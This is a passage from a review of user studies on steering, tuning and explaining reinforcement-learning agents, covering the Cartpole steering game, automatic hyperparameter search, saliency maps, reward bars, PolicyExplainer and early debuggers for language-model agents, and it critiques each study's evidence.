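A person can also steer the agent as it acts, without changing its policy. Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Actionable AI*, tested this with 22 pairs of people recruited through flyers, social media and local research communities. The agent was a partly trained Cartpole policy that could usually balance its pole but hadn't learned where the screen ended. The players had to get the cart past a series of gates that alternated between the right and left sides of the screen, without letting the pole fall or the cart leave the screen.

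One player controlled two circles that attracted the cart, more strongly when they were larger or closer. The other player could see the gates and the score but couldn't control anything, so the two had to talk. Nobody told them what the circles did or what the goal was. They watched three games with the circles in a fixed position and then had 30 minutes to play.

At each step, the cart had a 10% chance of moving at random. Otherwise, the program multiplied the policy's preference for each direction by the circles' preference and moved the cart in the direction with the larger product. Suppose the policy gives left 0.7 and right 0.3, while the circles give left 0.2 and right 0.8. Left scores 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and right scores 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the cart goes right. If the circles instead give left 0.4 and right 0.6, left scores 0.28 and right 0.18, so the cart goes left. The players could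 therefore overrule the policy only where the circles favoured the opposite direction more strongly than the policy favoured its own.

Boulard and colleagues report that 14 of the 22 pairs reached a good level of performance. A pair qualified by passing an average of at least one gate between failures, which is a low threshold because even the easiest level had four gates. Eight of the 14 averaged more than three gates, and the best pair averaged 11.3. One pair's game records were missing, so the 14 successes are out of 21 pairs.

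The more serious problem is that the study had no comparison group that left the circles alone. All seven of the weakest pairs did better on their first attempt than on later ones, which Boulard and colleagues attribute to the starting position of the circles. One of these pairs passed 12 gates in a row before touching the circles, then never passed more than one until its last attempt. The best pair also made few changes and let the cart swing by itself. The starting set-up could evidently sometimes do well on its own, so it isn't clear how much of the 14 pairs' success came from steering.

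Some pairs developed their own strategies. The pair that passed the most gates, 103, never moved the circles and only changed their sizes, making one larger and the other smaller to start the cart moving. Another pair kept a circle on each side of the cart and moved both along with it across the screen. Pairs could pause to talk, so their playing time varied. The strongest pairs played for about 21 minutes and the others for 12 or 13. More practice may have made the strongest pairs better, but pairs who were doing well may also have had less reason to pause.

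Good players did not need to understand accurately how the circles worked. Several described them as magnets that pushed the cart away, though the circles attracted it. When the cart moved towards a large circle, the pole tipped backwards, and the policy drove the cart the other way to catch it. The player saw the cart retreat, so the rule "bigger circles push" worked well enough to win. Twenty of the 22 people controlling the circles said they felt they had an effect, but their confidence does not show that they understood the circles. One of them, who said during the game, "I don't think I control anything", was in the pair that passed 103 gates.

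Boulard and colleagues conclude that people can configure an agent without explanations. But no pair received an explanation of the circles, so the study can't show whether one would have helped. The researchers suspect that a full explanation of the circles and the pole would have confused people. That is possible, but one sentence about making one circle larger to send the cart the other way might have saved the weakest pairs most of their half hour. Half the pairs learned in advance that an AI controlled the cart, but this made no difference to their results.

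The main limitation for developers is that steering leaves the policy unchanged. The circles come from a training technique in which a person steers the agent and then retrains it on the steered behaviour. Boulard and colleagues left out the retraining, so even after the best pair's session, the agent was no better at passing gates alone than before. A natural next experiment would be to retrain the policy on each pair's recorded games and count how many gates it passes without the circles.

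## Evidence on choosing hyperparameters

Anyone who retrains an agent, whether on recorded games or with a new reward function, also has to choose hyperparameters. A developer can judge a landing by watching it, but can't tell from a clip whether the learning rate should have been 0.001 or 0.0003.

### Why these settings are hard to choose

Many settings matter, and the most important ones change from task to task. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, varied 7 to 11 settings of three standard algorithms on simple control tasks, grid worlds and simulated robots. The worst value of a setting performed within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. One or two settings dominated each task, such as the learning rate on Acrobot, where a two-jointed arm must swing upwards, and the clip range on Pendulum. The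 clip range limits policy updates, and CybORGView fixes it to protect beginners, but for one simulated robot its value could determine whether the agent succeeded at all.

Settings can also interact, so the best value of one depends on another. In Booth and colleagues' simulations, changing the discount factor almost completely reordered the ranking of reward functions. But Eimer and colleagues looked for complex interactions among the training settings on Acrobot and Pendulum and found almost none.

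Every trial also takes a full training run, so trying just three values for each of seven settings means 3⁷ = 2,187 runs. At three hours a run, that would occupy one computer for nine months. Language models trained by reinforcement learning have the same problem. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that small changes in the learning rate or clipping ratio can greatly affect the final model, and proposes searching on a small stand-in model to save money.

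### How luck hides the better setting

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. It determines, among other things, the network's starting weights and the agent's exploratory moves. Two training runs with identical settings but different seeds can therefore produce a good agent and a useless one.

Suppose setting A beats setting B by 10 points on average, and each setting's scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 20. If a developer trains one agent with each, the difference between their scores averages 10 points but has a standard deviation of √(20² + 20²), or 28.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, B will come out ahead 36% of the time. With five runs of each setting, the developer will still pick the wrong one 21% of the time. Reducing that to 6% takes twenty runs of each, or 40 in total.

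Smoothing a training curve reduces the visible noise within one run, but not the differences between runs with different random seeds. If each setting is run only once, a gap between two smoothed curves may be due entirely to the seeds. Plotting several seeds for each setting would show how much the results overlap.

Trying more settings makes the problem worse. If a developer tests twenty equally good settings once each, the winner will score about 37 points above its true average through luck alone. Eimer and colleagues saw tuned agents fall short in this way on Acrobot, where lower scores are better. Settings found by an automatic search called DEHB averaged 71 on the seed used for tuning but 341 on new seeds. Tuning on several seeds helped some searches but not others, so the researchers recommend always testing the final settings on seeds not used for tuning.

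### Automatic search, step by step

Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to decide which settings to try next. Salt and Gallagher (2025), in *Hyperparameter Optimisation with Practical Interpretability and Explanation Methods in Probabilistic Curriculum Learning*, describe a popular version, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE). The developer first gives a range for each setting and a score to improve. The program picks some settings at random and trains an agent with each. It then divides these trials into a better group and a worse group, and estimates two curves. The first, l(x), shows how common the value x is in the better group, and the second, g(x), shows how common it is in the worse one. The next trial uses the value with the highest ratio:

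l(x) / g(x)

Suppose the program has tried 20 learning rates and put the best five in the better group. Near 0.001, l (the curve for the better group) is 0.6 and g (the curve for the rest) is 0.2, a ratio of 3. Near 0.01, l is 0.1 and g is 0.4, a ratio of 0.25. The program therefore tries a value near 0.001, adds the result to its records and estimates both curves again. If values near 0.001 start to perform poorly, g rises there and the search moves elsewhere. The program stops when the budget runs out.

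The developer doesn't need to understand the learning rate to run this search. But the program doesn't account for chance variation in the scores, so one lucky training run can put a bad setting in the better group.

Eimer and colleagues compared several automatic searches with settings that specialists had tuned and published, on three simulated robots and three video games. DEHB, which tries many settings briefly and continues only the promising ones, did best. With a budget of 16 training runs, its average rank (1 is best) on new seeds was 1.3 on the robots, compared with 1.7 for the published settings. On the games, DEHB averaged 1.7 and the published settings 2.0, although the specialists had used 810 runs to tune theirs. Random search, which is also automatic, ranked below the published settings on both sets of tasks. The study is good evidence that a well-chosen search can replace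 much expert labour, but it doesn't compare automatic search with people using a visual tool.

### AgentForge and its low-code interface

*AGENTFORGE* (Fernandes and Oulasvirta, 2024) offers automatic search to people outside machine learning, such as cognitive scientists who use agents to model human decisions. The user lists the settings and their ranges in a configuration file and supplies Python code for the agent's environment and for scoring trained agents. AgentForge then runs the search using TPE, random search or particle swarm optimisation. It can search over reward weights and network size as well as training settings. Although the platform is low-code, it still requires some Python, so it is better suited to scientists who know the language than to designers who don't.

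The evaluation measured the agents' rewards and involved no users. Fernandes and Oulasvirta used a version of Lunar Lander in which the agent sees only the screen's pixels, and gave each method 400 trials to tune 12 settings. The best agent found by TPE averaged a reward of 172 over 300 test episodes, compared with 119 for particle swarm optimisation and 84 for random search. All three fell short of 200, the reward at which an episode counts as solved. They give one result per method, so the differences could partly reflect lucky random seeds. Fernandes and Oulasvirta leave a user study, a graphical interface and better handling of the variation between training runs to later work.

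The results also show that much still depends on the user, who has to choose the range to search. Fernandes and Oulasvirta let the discount factor range from 0.4 to 0.8, and all three searches ended within 0.01 of the upper limit. The best value may well lie above 0.8, outside the range searched. At 0.8, a reward 20 steps away counts for only about 1% of its value, though an episode could last 1,024 steps. A novice who sets a poor range gets the best agent within that range and can't tell from the final score that a better one lies outside it.

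Time is another obstacle. Each trial took about three hours on a powerful consumer graphics card, so 400 trials would have taken 50 days if run one after another. Running eight at once cut this to a week, still much longer than the overnight training the Electronic Arts team wanted.

### Charts that guide the search

Charts of past trials could help a developer choose better hyperparameter ranges. Salt and Gallagher used TPE to choose individual settings for agents that learned to reach points in a maze, and used histograms of the values from successful trials to adjust the ranges. If the values bunched at one end of a range, they moved the range in that direction.

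Salt and Gallagher also used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs that produced it, to work out how much each setting contributed to an agent's predicted score. The predictions came from a model they had trained on the settings and scores of about 800 trials. Suppose the model predicts a score of 50 for a typical trial, 60 with a higher learning rate, 54 with a smaller batch of training data and 70 with both. The learning rate adds 10 points if it changes first and 16 if it changes second, so its contribution is the average, 13. The batch size adds 4 or 10, which averages to 7 and accounts for the rest of the 20-point gain.

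The most important setting in Salt and Gallagher's study, which controlled how many easy practice goals the training left out, shows how hard such charts are to use. Low values looked better in the first histogram, so they moved the range from 0.5–0.8 down to 0.01–0.6. In the next histogram, most successes fell between 0.4 and 0.5, and they concluded that the move had been correct. High values then looked better in the SHAP charts, and the final range was 0.5–0.8 again. The best value may have changed, since other ranges had changed in the meantime, but they don't report whether agents trained with the final ranges did better than those trained with the first. They warn that histograms ignore interactions and that a model built on 800 trials may predict poorly.

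In *Optimizing Deep Q-Learning Experience Replay with SHAP Explanations*, Sullivan and Longo (2023) trained agents in 23 simulations, mostly Atari games, and reduced the size of the replay buffer in steps from a million experiences to 500. At each size they recorded the rewards and drew a SHAP heatmap, which highlights the parts of the game image that affected the agent's choice. They report that the buffer could shrink by more than 40% in 18 of the 23 simulations.

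The heatmaps probably contributed little to that result. Sullivan and Longo used statistical tests to compare rewards at each buffer size and used the heatmaps to explain what the agents had learned, so a developer could have found the same sizes without them. Some of the reductions may also have had no effect. In five of the 18 simulations, the buffer shrank only from a million entries to 500,000. Each agent trained for 200 episodes, so unless episodes averaged more than 2,500 steps, the smaller buffer never ran out of room and held the same data as the larger one.

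In both studies, the researchers report no users other than themselves, so the results don't show whether a non-expert could read the charts correctly.

### People tuning with a display

In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) watched 31 people with different levels of experience tune an image classifier, which is a simpler job than tuning an agent. Eight of them had no experience of deep learning. Each person had up to two hours to adjust 15 settings. A web page showed the training error live and listed the accuracy of earlier attempts, and people could stop a run that looked unpromising.

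More experienced people produced more accurate classifiers (a rank correlation of 0.60) and needed fewer attempts. Novices most often explained their choices as guesses. Many of them immediately changed optional settings, while most of the others left those at their defaults at first. Everyone who started from the defaults ended with an accuracy above 50%, compared with an average of 42% for settings chosen at random. Starting from the defaults is therefore sensible advice for a beginner, though experience may explain much of the difference. The live display evidently didn't remove the novices' disadvantage, and since everyone had the same display, the study can't show whether it helped them.

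*Guided Hyperparameter Tuning Through Visualization and Inference* (Joo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) compared two versions of a dashboard that draws each trained model as a line across parallel axes, one for each setting and each measure of performance. The fuller version also ranks the settings by importance and highlights promising ranges. Four people with deep-learning experience each used one version for image classification and the other for translation. They could still identify the important settings without these suggestions, though this took considerable effort on the translation task, and they were more confident with them. Nobody trained a new model with the ranges they had chosen, so the study measured understanding and confidence but not whether tuning improved. Participants also asked for evidence that the suggestions were reliable, which is reasonable because people easily over-trust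 displays.

Other evaluations leave out the comparison. For *HyperTendril* (2020), a visual tool for tuning neural networks, the researchers interviewed its three most active users (two engineers and a research scientist). The study of *ATMSeer* (2019), which displays and controls an automatic search, recruited 13 graduate students with experience in machine learning or data science. The researchers decided that comparing it with a basic system would be unfair because the basic system gave people too little information to make informed decisions. But such a comparison would have tested whether the extra information leads to better decisions.

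No published study appears to have had novices tune an agent's hyperparameters with and without a visual tool and then measured the resulting agents. There also appears to be no controlled comparison between people tuning an agent with a visual tool and an automatic search with the same computing budget.

### Supplying knowledge without a visual tool

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that developers can improve a learning agent with very little visual feedback. Students wrote their knowledge of a game into the learning program and saw only win rates or a graph of average scores. In Pursuit, the plain learner took 144 turns on average to catch the prey during training. The students' similarity functions cut this to 110, and their shaping rewards cut it to 45. Combining each student's two pieces of code lowered the average to 37. However, poor code made the few failed agents score between 4 and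 120 times worse than the plain learner.

The researchers also recruited three expert programmers, one for each game, and let them take as long as they liked. The soccer and Pursuit experts beat the plain learner with every technique. The Mario expert spent two hours or more on each main technique and trained agents over 200,000 games, while the students had 45 minutes and 7,500 games. The experts had more experience, time and training runs than the students, so their results can't show which of these a novice most needs.

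Even the Pursuit expert misjudged which technique had worked best. He called similarity functions the most appropriate. After the researchers told him that his shaping reward had produced a better agent, he named both. He had tried about a dozen shaping rewards, and the first was the best.

These experiments tested code rather than hyperparameters and had no group with a visual tool, so they can't show what such a tool would have added. They do show that developers can greatly improve an agent without one.

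### Language models as tuners

A developer could also ask a language model to choose the settings. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the training of a small language model. Each of nine methods had 24 hours on one graphics processor, with five minutes per trial. The researchers ran each search with three seeds. Most methods adjusted a fixed list of 14 settings, but one let the language model rewrite the training code. The starting settings scored about 0.991, where lower is better.

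| Method | Best score, average of three searches | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Best language-model method limited to the 14 settings | 0.9862 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 rewriting the code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 combined with a classical search | 0.9739 | 17% |

The language-model method limited to the 14 settings received the full history of earlier trials, yet its proposed settings ran out of memory almost as often as those from random search. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models struggle to keep track of a search. The combined method avoids this by leaving the record-keeping to a classical program. On 30% of trials, that program passes its current best guess and recent results to the language model, which can replace the proposed settings.

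Ferreira and colleagues also write that Opus 4.6 fell short of TPE when it rewrote the code. But the gap was 0.0002, and the standard deviation between searches was about 0.002 for each method. With three searches each, the order of those two methods could easily be due to chance. The combined method's lead is clearer, though it also rests on three searches, and newer language models have appeared since.

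The result may not carry over to agents, which often take hours to train and vary more between seeds. Unlike TPE, language models can give non-experts a reason in words for the settings they suggest. In *Small LLMs with Expert Blocks Are Good Enough for Hyperparamter Tuning* (2025), a small language model receives a summary of the training so far and returns new settings with a brief justification. A developer could read that justification more easily than a SHAP chart, but it can be plausible even when the settings are bad, so the developer would still have to test them by training the agent on several seeds.

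## Tests of whether explanations help people understand an agent

Explanations are supposed to help with tuning by giving the developer a correct understanding of the agent. Researchers usually test for this understanding by having people study an explanation, then predict the agent's next action, describe how it decides, or name its goal. In nearly all of these experiments, nobody then changes the agent.

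### Explaining one decision at a time

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) describes an early test of saliency maps in which people watched a clip of Pacman and judged whether a map matched it. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second, only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues compared saliency maps with a display called reward bars. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. About half were engineering students, and 97 had played strategy games for at least ten hours.

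The agent played a simple strategy game in which it attacked one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost them for damage to itself or its allies. One group of participants saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and a control group saw neither. Participants first predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice and their group's explanation, if any.

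Reward bars split the agent's Q-value, its prediction of future reward, by type of reward:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Suppose the agent predicts that attacking a large fort will earn 120 points for damage to the enemy and lose 80 for damage to allies, a total of 40. For a small fort, it predicts a gain of 50 and a loss of 20, a total of 30. The agent attacks the large fort, and the bars show that it accepts more harm to its allies in return for more damage to the enemy. Vizarel's component chart, by contrast, plots rewards the agent has already received.

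To make the saliency maps, the program changed one property of an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, and recalculated the predictions. The more a prediction changed, the brighter the object appeared.

After the last decision, participants described how the agent made its choices. The researchers scored these descriptions against four basic ideas, each worth 25%. People who saw both displays scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people with reward bars scored higher than those without (p = 0.012), while the advantage for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

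The scoring probably favoured the reward bars. One of the four ideas was that the agent tries to maximise its score, and the tutorial had described the bars as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future". Of the 46 people who mentioned this idea, 36 had seen the bars, and some of them may have been repeating the tutorial.

Some participants used the bars to find a real fault, which is a better sign that the bars helped. The agent expected heavy penalties for harming its allies even when it attacked an enemy. It had learned from its own exploratory moves, which sometimes hit allies at random, so its predictions included the penalties for future accidents. Eight people noticed this, all of whom had seen the reward bars. They were only about one in eight of the people with bars, but nobody had asked them to look for faults.

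Anderson and colleagues also report that 10 of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently near death had seen saliency maps. About half of all participants saw the maps, so a split this uneven would often happen by chance. In the prediction task, accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group showed signs of improving with practice.

### Choosing which moments to inspect

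Anderson and colleagues chose which decisions people saw, but a developer with thousands of recorded decisions needs a way to find the important ones. HIGHLIGHTS, a method Amir and Amir published in 2018, does this automatically. It scores each situation by the gap between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values, then builds a short video from the highest-scoring moments.

PolicyExplainer, the question-answering tool mentioned earlier, ranks situations with a similar formula:

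C(s) = max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a)

The choice of formula affects which moments the developer sees. Suppose the four moves at one junction have Q-values of 12, 11, 11 and −6, so three are good and one is terrible. The best value is 18 above the worst and 5 above the average. At another junction the values are 12, 0, 0 and 0, so only one move is good, and the gaps are 12 and 9. HIGHLIGHTS, which uses the gap between best and worst, would show the first junction before the second, while PolicyExplainer, which uses the gap between best and average, would rank the second higher.

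Both formulas rely on the agent's own predictions, which is a weakness for debugging. In the block game, the faulty agent earned the same point wherever a block landed, so it would value every landing place about equally. The drops would score close to zero under either formula, and the summary could leave out the moments that reveal the fault.

*I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that HIGHLIGHTS has helped people understand what agents can do, but that it can fail to distinguish between them. If two agents behave alike in the moments they rate as important, their summaries can look alike even when one agent is far better. The paper proposes a method that shows people where the two policies disagree. This is closer to what a developer needs after retraining an agent, which is to see what has changed.

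Researchers have also added explanations of single decisions to these clips. Huber and colleagues (2021) combined HIGHLIGHTS with saliency maps and found that the maps did not significantly improve most results. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes two experiments in which researchers combined HIGHLIGHTS with reward bars and asked participants to rank an agent's priorities. Because the bars take time to read, the researchers showed them with still images instead of video, and participants lost the context that a clip provides. A developer with limited time faces the same trade-off between studying the bars and seeing the context.

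A person can also choose the moments by following a fixed set of questions, as in after-action review, which began in the US Army in the 1970s to assess soldiers' decisions. A research team at Oregon State University adapted it for people who know a field well but don't know AI. The reviewer writes down what should happen at a decision, watches what the agent does, and then explains why it happened. Writing the prediction first makes it harder to decide afterwards that the agent's choice was obvious.

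*Why did my AI agent lose?*, by Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, extended the process to long games. The reviewer first looks at charts of the whole game to find a suspicious period, then reviews individual decisions within it, and then opens a tree of the futures the agent considered. The paper's example is a custom game built with the StarCraft 2 engine, in which two players buy troops every 30 seconds.

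In the example, a fictional reviewer called Jane sees her agent's base lose health quickly from decision 13. She works backwards and finds that at decision 11 the enemy bought nine marines, a type of soldier, when the agent had expected one unit of another type. Jane predicts the agent will defend that side of the map, but it buys troops for the opposite side.

Jane then finds a stranger problem in the tree for decision 13. The agent predicted a 98.7% chance of winning with one purchase, but only 0.5% with a nearly identical purchase that had one fewer marine. Marines are the weakest unit in the game, so she reports that the agent's predictions are too sensitive to them. A strategy-game player could spot this without knowing how the network works.

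Tabatabai and colleagues base the scenario on their own trained agent but report no user study of the new tool. They say their team's earlier studies showed that the process helped people understand agents and find more bugs. But in those studies the researchers had picked out decisions with known problems, so participants did not have to find them, which is the difficulty the new tool addresses. Jane's part in the scenario also ends when she suggests that the engineers train the agent more on situations where the enemy has a small advantage on one side, which might not fix the oversensitive predictions.

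### Asking questions and reading dashboards

*Why? Why not? When?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2022) presents PolicyExplainer, a tool that lets people ask why an agent chose an action, why it didn't choose another, and when it takes a given action. The tool generates answers from a decision tree fitted to the agent's policy. Each path through the tree is a series of tests on the situation, such as whether a taxi already has its passenger, and leads to an action. The tree agreed with the policy at least 99% of the time.

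To answer "why", the program lists the tests on the path that led to the action. For "why not", it finds the most similar situation in which the agent would have taken the other action and shows the two paths together. For "when", it shows the three paths that cover the most situations for that action.

Ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning used PolicyExplainer, which explains an agent with charts, and a text version that answered the same kinds of question in sentences. The order varied between students. They took an average of 40 seconds to understand answers to "why" questions with the charts and 98 seconds with the text. For "when" questions, they took about 56 seconds with either version. These averages leave out an unreported number of trials in which students gave up on the text.

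Students rated the charts much better than the text for understanding, trust and mental effort. For understanding, the lowest rating of the charts was above the highest rating of the text. However, in every trial that students finished, they interpreted the explanation correctly with either version. The experiment therefore shows that students found the charts easier to use, and perhaps that fewer gave up, but not that those who finished understood the charts better than the text.

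The two versions also differed in content as well as format. The text version listed every condition that applied, in long sentences, while PolicyExplainer limited its "when" answers to three conditions. A short written answer might have done nearly as well as a chart.

One test agent was a robot that could hold two boxes but had learned to carry only one. When a user asks why the robot did not pick up a second box, PolicyExplainer shows that it picks up a box only when it is carrying nothing. This answer correctly describes the rule but doesn't show whether the reward function or something else in the training produced it, so a developer who wanted the robot to carry two boxes would still not know what to change.

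Mishra and colleagues also demonstrated PolicyExplainer to three HIV researchers, using an agent that recommends drug treatments. A member of Mishra's team operated the interface while the researchers decided what to examine. The researchers found the answers easy to interpret, but one asked whether the agent could adapt to a physician's response, which PolicyExplainer has no control for.

*A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest test with software engineers. Their dashboard, XRL-DINE, explains an agent that manages a simulated web application. The agent can add or remove servers and change how many visitors see optional content such as recommendations. Its reward function combines user satisfaction, revenue and running costs, weighted 4, 2 and 1.

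XRL-DINE draws a separate set of bars for each of these three goals, like the reward bars in the strategy game. It also marks decisions in which one goal would have favoured a different action. In the researchers' example, traffic rises and the agent cuts the optional content. The dashboard marks this decision because the revenue goal alone would have favoured adding a server.

All 54 participants counted as software engineers, but 82% were students or academic researchers and only 11% said they worked in industry. They completed an online questionnaire with eight multiple-choice tasks, such as identifying the goal behind a decision. On average they answered 76% correctly, where random answers would be expected to score 21%, and took 77 seconds per task. Questions about why the agent had preferred one action to another were the hardest (72% correct).

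Metzger and colleagues decided against a comparison group because they thought people without XRL-DINE would have had no realistic chance of solving the tasks. But a control group could have used only the dashboard's ordinary charts of the application's state, the rewards and the agent's actions. Without that comparison, the 76% shows that most people could read the dashboard, but not how much its special explanations contributed.

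The sample may also make the tool look better than it is, because the analysis leaves out another 23 people who began the questionnaire but didn't finish it. On the other hand, only 22 of the 54 who finished had correctly answered all the questions that checked whether they understood the instructions, and these 22 scored 82%. Of the answers about usefulness, 64% were positive, compared with 53% of those about ease of use, and nearly a third of participants had trouble learning to operate the dashboard.

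Metzger and colleagues suggest that an engineer who disliked the agent's strategy could change the reward function. The participants never saw the reward function, so the tasks could not test whether they would have changed the right weight.

### Recognising an agent's goal

The Ms. Pacman experiment by Towers and colleagues came closer to debugging a reward function because people had to pick the agent's goal from four candidates. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation and said how confident they were. In the table, confident answers are those for which people chose "confident" or "very confident".

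| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when confident | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence about the next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People did clearly better than that on all four goals only with the clips, and even then just 44 of the 100 people identified at least three correctly. Fewer than ten did with each of the other explanations.

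Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Across all four explanations, people gave 859 confident answers, and 38% of them were right. Higher confidence usually meant higher accuracy with clips, but only 21% of the 48 "very confident" answers people gave with the sentence were right.

People's ratings of their own understanding were also a poor guide to their accuracy. The reward forecast got the lowest average rating but led to the second-highest accuracy. At every level of self-rated understanding, people were at least 20 percentage points more accurate with the clips than with the sentence. A developer who chose between these displays by user ratings could easily pick the sentence over the forecast.

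About half the time, people using the forecast recognised the agent that lost points for staying alive, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards. They did little better than chance on the other three goals. So the forecast could help someone spot a reward with the wrong sign, but it wouldn't help them distinguish between several goals with positive rewards.

Saliency maps tended to mislead people. For each of the four goals, the option they chose most often was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people think matter for a given goal differ from those that matter to the network. Someone who sees a highlighted dot may assume the agent is trying to eat it, regardless of the agent's actual goal.

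The test favoured explanations that covered more than one move. An agent that steps left could be eating dots, chasing ghosts or escaping from them, so a saliency map or a sentence about the next action was unlikely to reveal its goal. Those displays might do better on a question about one mistaken move. The study also had no group without an explanation. The best explanation was a video of the agent playing, so it would be useful to know whether an ordinary replay works just as well.

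### Designers who understood the settings but could not use them

In most of these experiments, people only observed the agent. QUBE, a browser tool, also let designers change the agent's settings. Myers, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *A Game-Based Approach for Helping Designers Learn Machine Learning Concepts*, tested it with 21 people, mostly from game design, digital media and animation. None had formal training in machine learning, and on average they rated their programming experience 5.4 out of 10.

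QUBE shows a Q-learning agent as it learns to cross a maze while avoiding ghosts. The user can draw the maze and adjust five settings: the reward for reaching the goal, the penalty for hitting a ghost, how far ghosts move, the learning rate and the discount factor. The Q-values appear on the maze, with arrows along the most likely path. A sentence beside each setting explains its effect and updates when the user changes the setting.

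After a tutorial, each designer had up to 40 minutes to create two mazes however they liked. Before and after the session, the designers defined machine learning and Q-learning in their own words, and three researchers scored the definitions from 0 to 4. The average score for machine learning rose from 1.61 to 2.26 (p = 0.003). Nobody could define Q-learning correctly at first, and the average score afterwards was 2.08. The designers' confidence in their understanding rose from 2.54 to 3.52 out of 5.

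The designers could explain the individual settings reasonably well, with average scores between 2.04 and 2.71, but they often didn't know which one to change when they wanted the agent to behave in a certain way. Each explanation covered one setting in isolation, while the agent's behaviour depended on how the settings worked together. The ranges of available values confused sixteen people. Some picked a middle value to be safe, and five left the settings alone after the tutorial and worked only on the maze.

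Twelve designers also struggled to understand that the agent keeps what it learned in earlier training. One set the ghosts to stay still and was puzzled that the agent still avoided a path they had once blocked. He blamed the learning rate, but the cause was that he hadn't reset the agent. If the Q-value for entering that path is −10 and the learning rate is 0.1, one safe visit with no reward changes it to −10 + 0.1 × (0 + 10) = −9. Most of the old penalty remains, and because the agent avoids the path, it rarely returns to learn that it is safe.

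The display showed the number relevant to diagnosing the problem, a low value for the path, but not that this value came from an earlier version of the maze. A label showing when the agent last updated each value might have helped more than another definition of the learning rate.

Myers and colleagues conclude that the tool improved high-level understanding but didn't help people design with it. Of the studies here, theirs shows most clearly that understanding may not turn into skill. However, they measured understanding by scoring the definitions, while they judged design ability from recordings and interviews, without setting a target that every agent had to reach. The study also had no control group, so the tutorial alone might have produced the gains.

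The designers' understanding was also limited. A 2 on the scoring scale means a broadly correct definition with some errors. The designers' difficulty with tuning may therefore show that a beginner's understanding isn't enough, rather than that understanding doesn't help. Myers and colleagues recommend teaching settings through practical goals, such as building an agent that explores more, and showing how the settings combine. They had not yet tested this approach.

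### When understanding can stand in for tuning

Understanding is worth testing because a developer must find a fault before deliberately fixing it. In the strategy game, only people with reward bars noticed that the agent went too far to avoid harming its allies, so only they would have had a reason to change how it learned.

Sometimes a developer who finds the fault knows almost exactly how to fix it. In the Lunar Lander study, two people accidentally rewarded the spacecraft for flying away from the landing pad. Anyone who recognised that goal from a clip would know to reverse the sign of the distance reward. In cases like this, where the fault is in the reward function, the developer can edit it and one obvious change should correct it, a test of whether people can identify an agent's goal can reasonably stand in for a test of whether they can tune it.

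Most tuning requires a developer to predict how the agent will behave after a change and further training, but these quizzes only test understanding of the current agent. An engineer may correctly read from XRL-DINE that the web agent puts user satisfaction ahead of revenue, yet still not know whether to raise the revenue weight from 2 to 3 or to 5, or whether either change would create a new problem. In the Hungry-Thirsty experiment, even people trained in reinforcement learning often chose such numbers badly.

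Some of the Cartpole players got good results without an accurate understanding, so a low quiz score doesn't prove that someone will fail to improve an agent.

A low score on a test of goal recognition counts against an explanation. If people can't recognise an agent's goal from a saliency map, the map is unlikely to help them correct a reward function. A high score is harder to interpret, because it shows only that people can recognise the goal, which is the first step. Researchers could learn much more by asking each participant to make one change to the reward function, then training an agent with it. For a small game, that would take little extra work from the participant and would show whether the people who understood the fault could also repair it.

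## User studies of debuggers for language-model agents

Developers can test a repair much more quickly with a language-model agent, because they can change a prompt and rerun the agent without training anything. Several debuggers now let developers stop a failed run, go back to an earlier point and try something different. Researchers have tested three of these debuggers on groups of 8 to 14 people.

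### What a trace contains

A language-model agent works in a loop, and its trace records each round. In a round, ordinary code sends the model a prompt, and the model replies, often with some reasoning and a request to use a tool, such as a web search. The code runs the tool and adds the result to the next prompt. An agent that writes software also changes files during the loop. Hutter and Pradel (2026) point out in *AgentStepper* that developers usually can't see these intermediate changes, because the agent edits its own copy of the code and hands over only the final version.

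Traces quickly become too long to read in full. Hutter and Pradel cite research in which the average run used between 23,000 and 1.2 million tokens, depending on the agent. The root cause of a failure may also be far from the end. Across the collections of runs in *LongRCA Bench* (2026), the median run length ranged from 51 to 257.5 steps, and the median distance from the root cause to the end ranged from 24 to 186 steps.

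One mistake also tends to cause others. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 runs in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. A wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. A developer who scrolls back from a bad answer will therefore probably see many consequences of the first mistake before reaching it.

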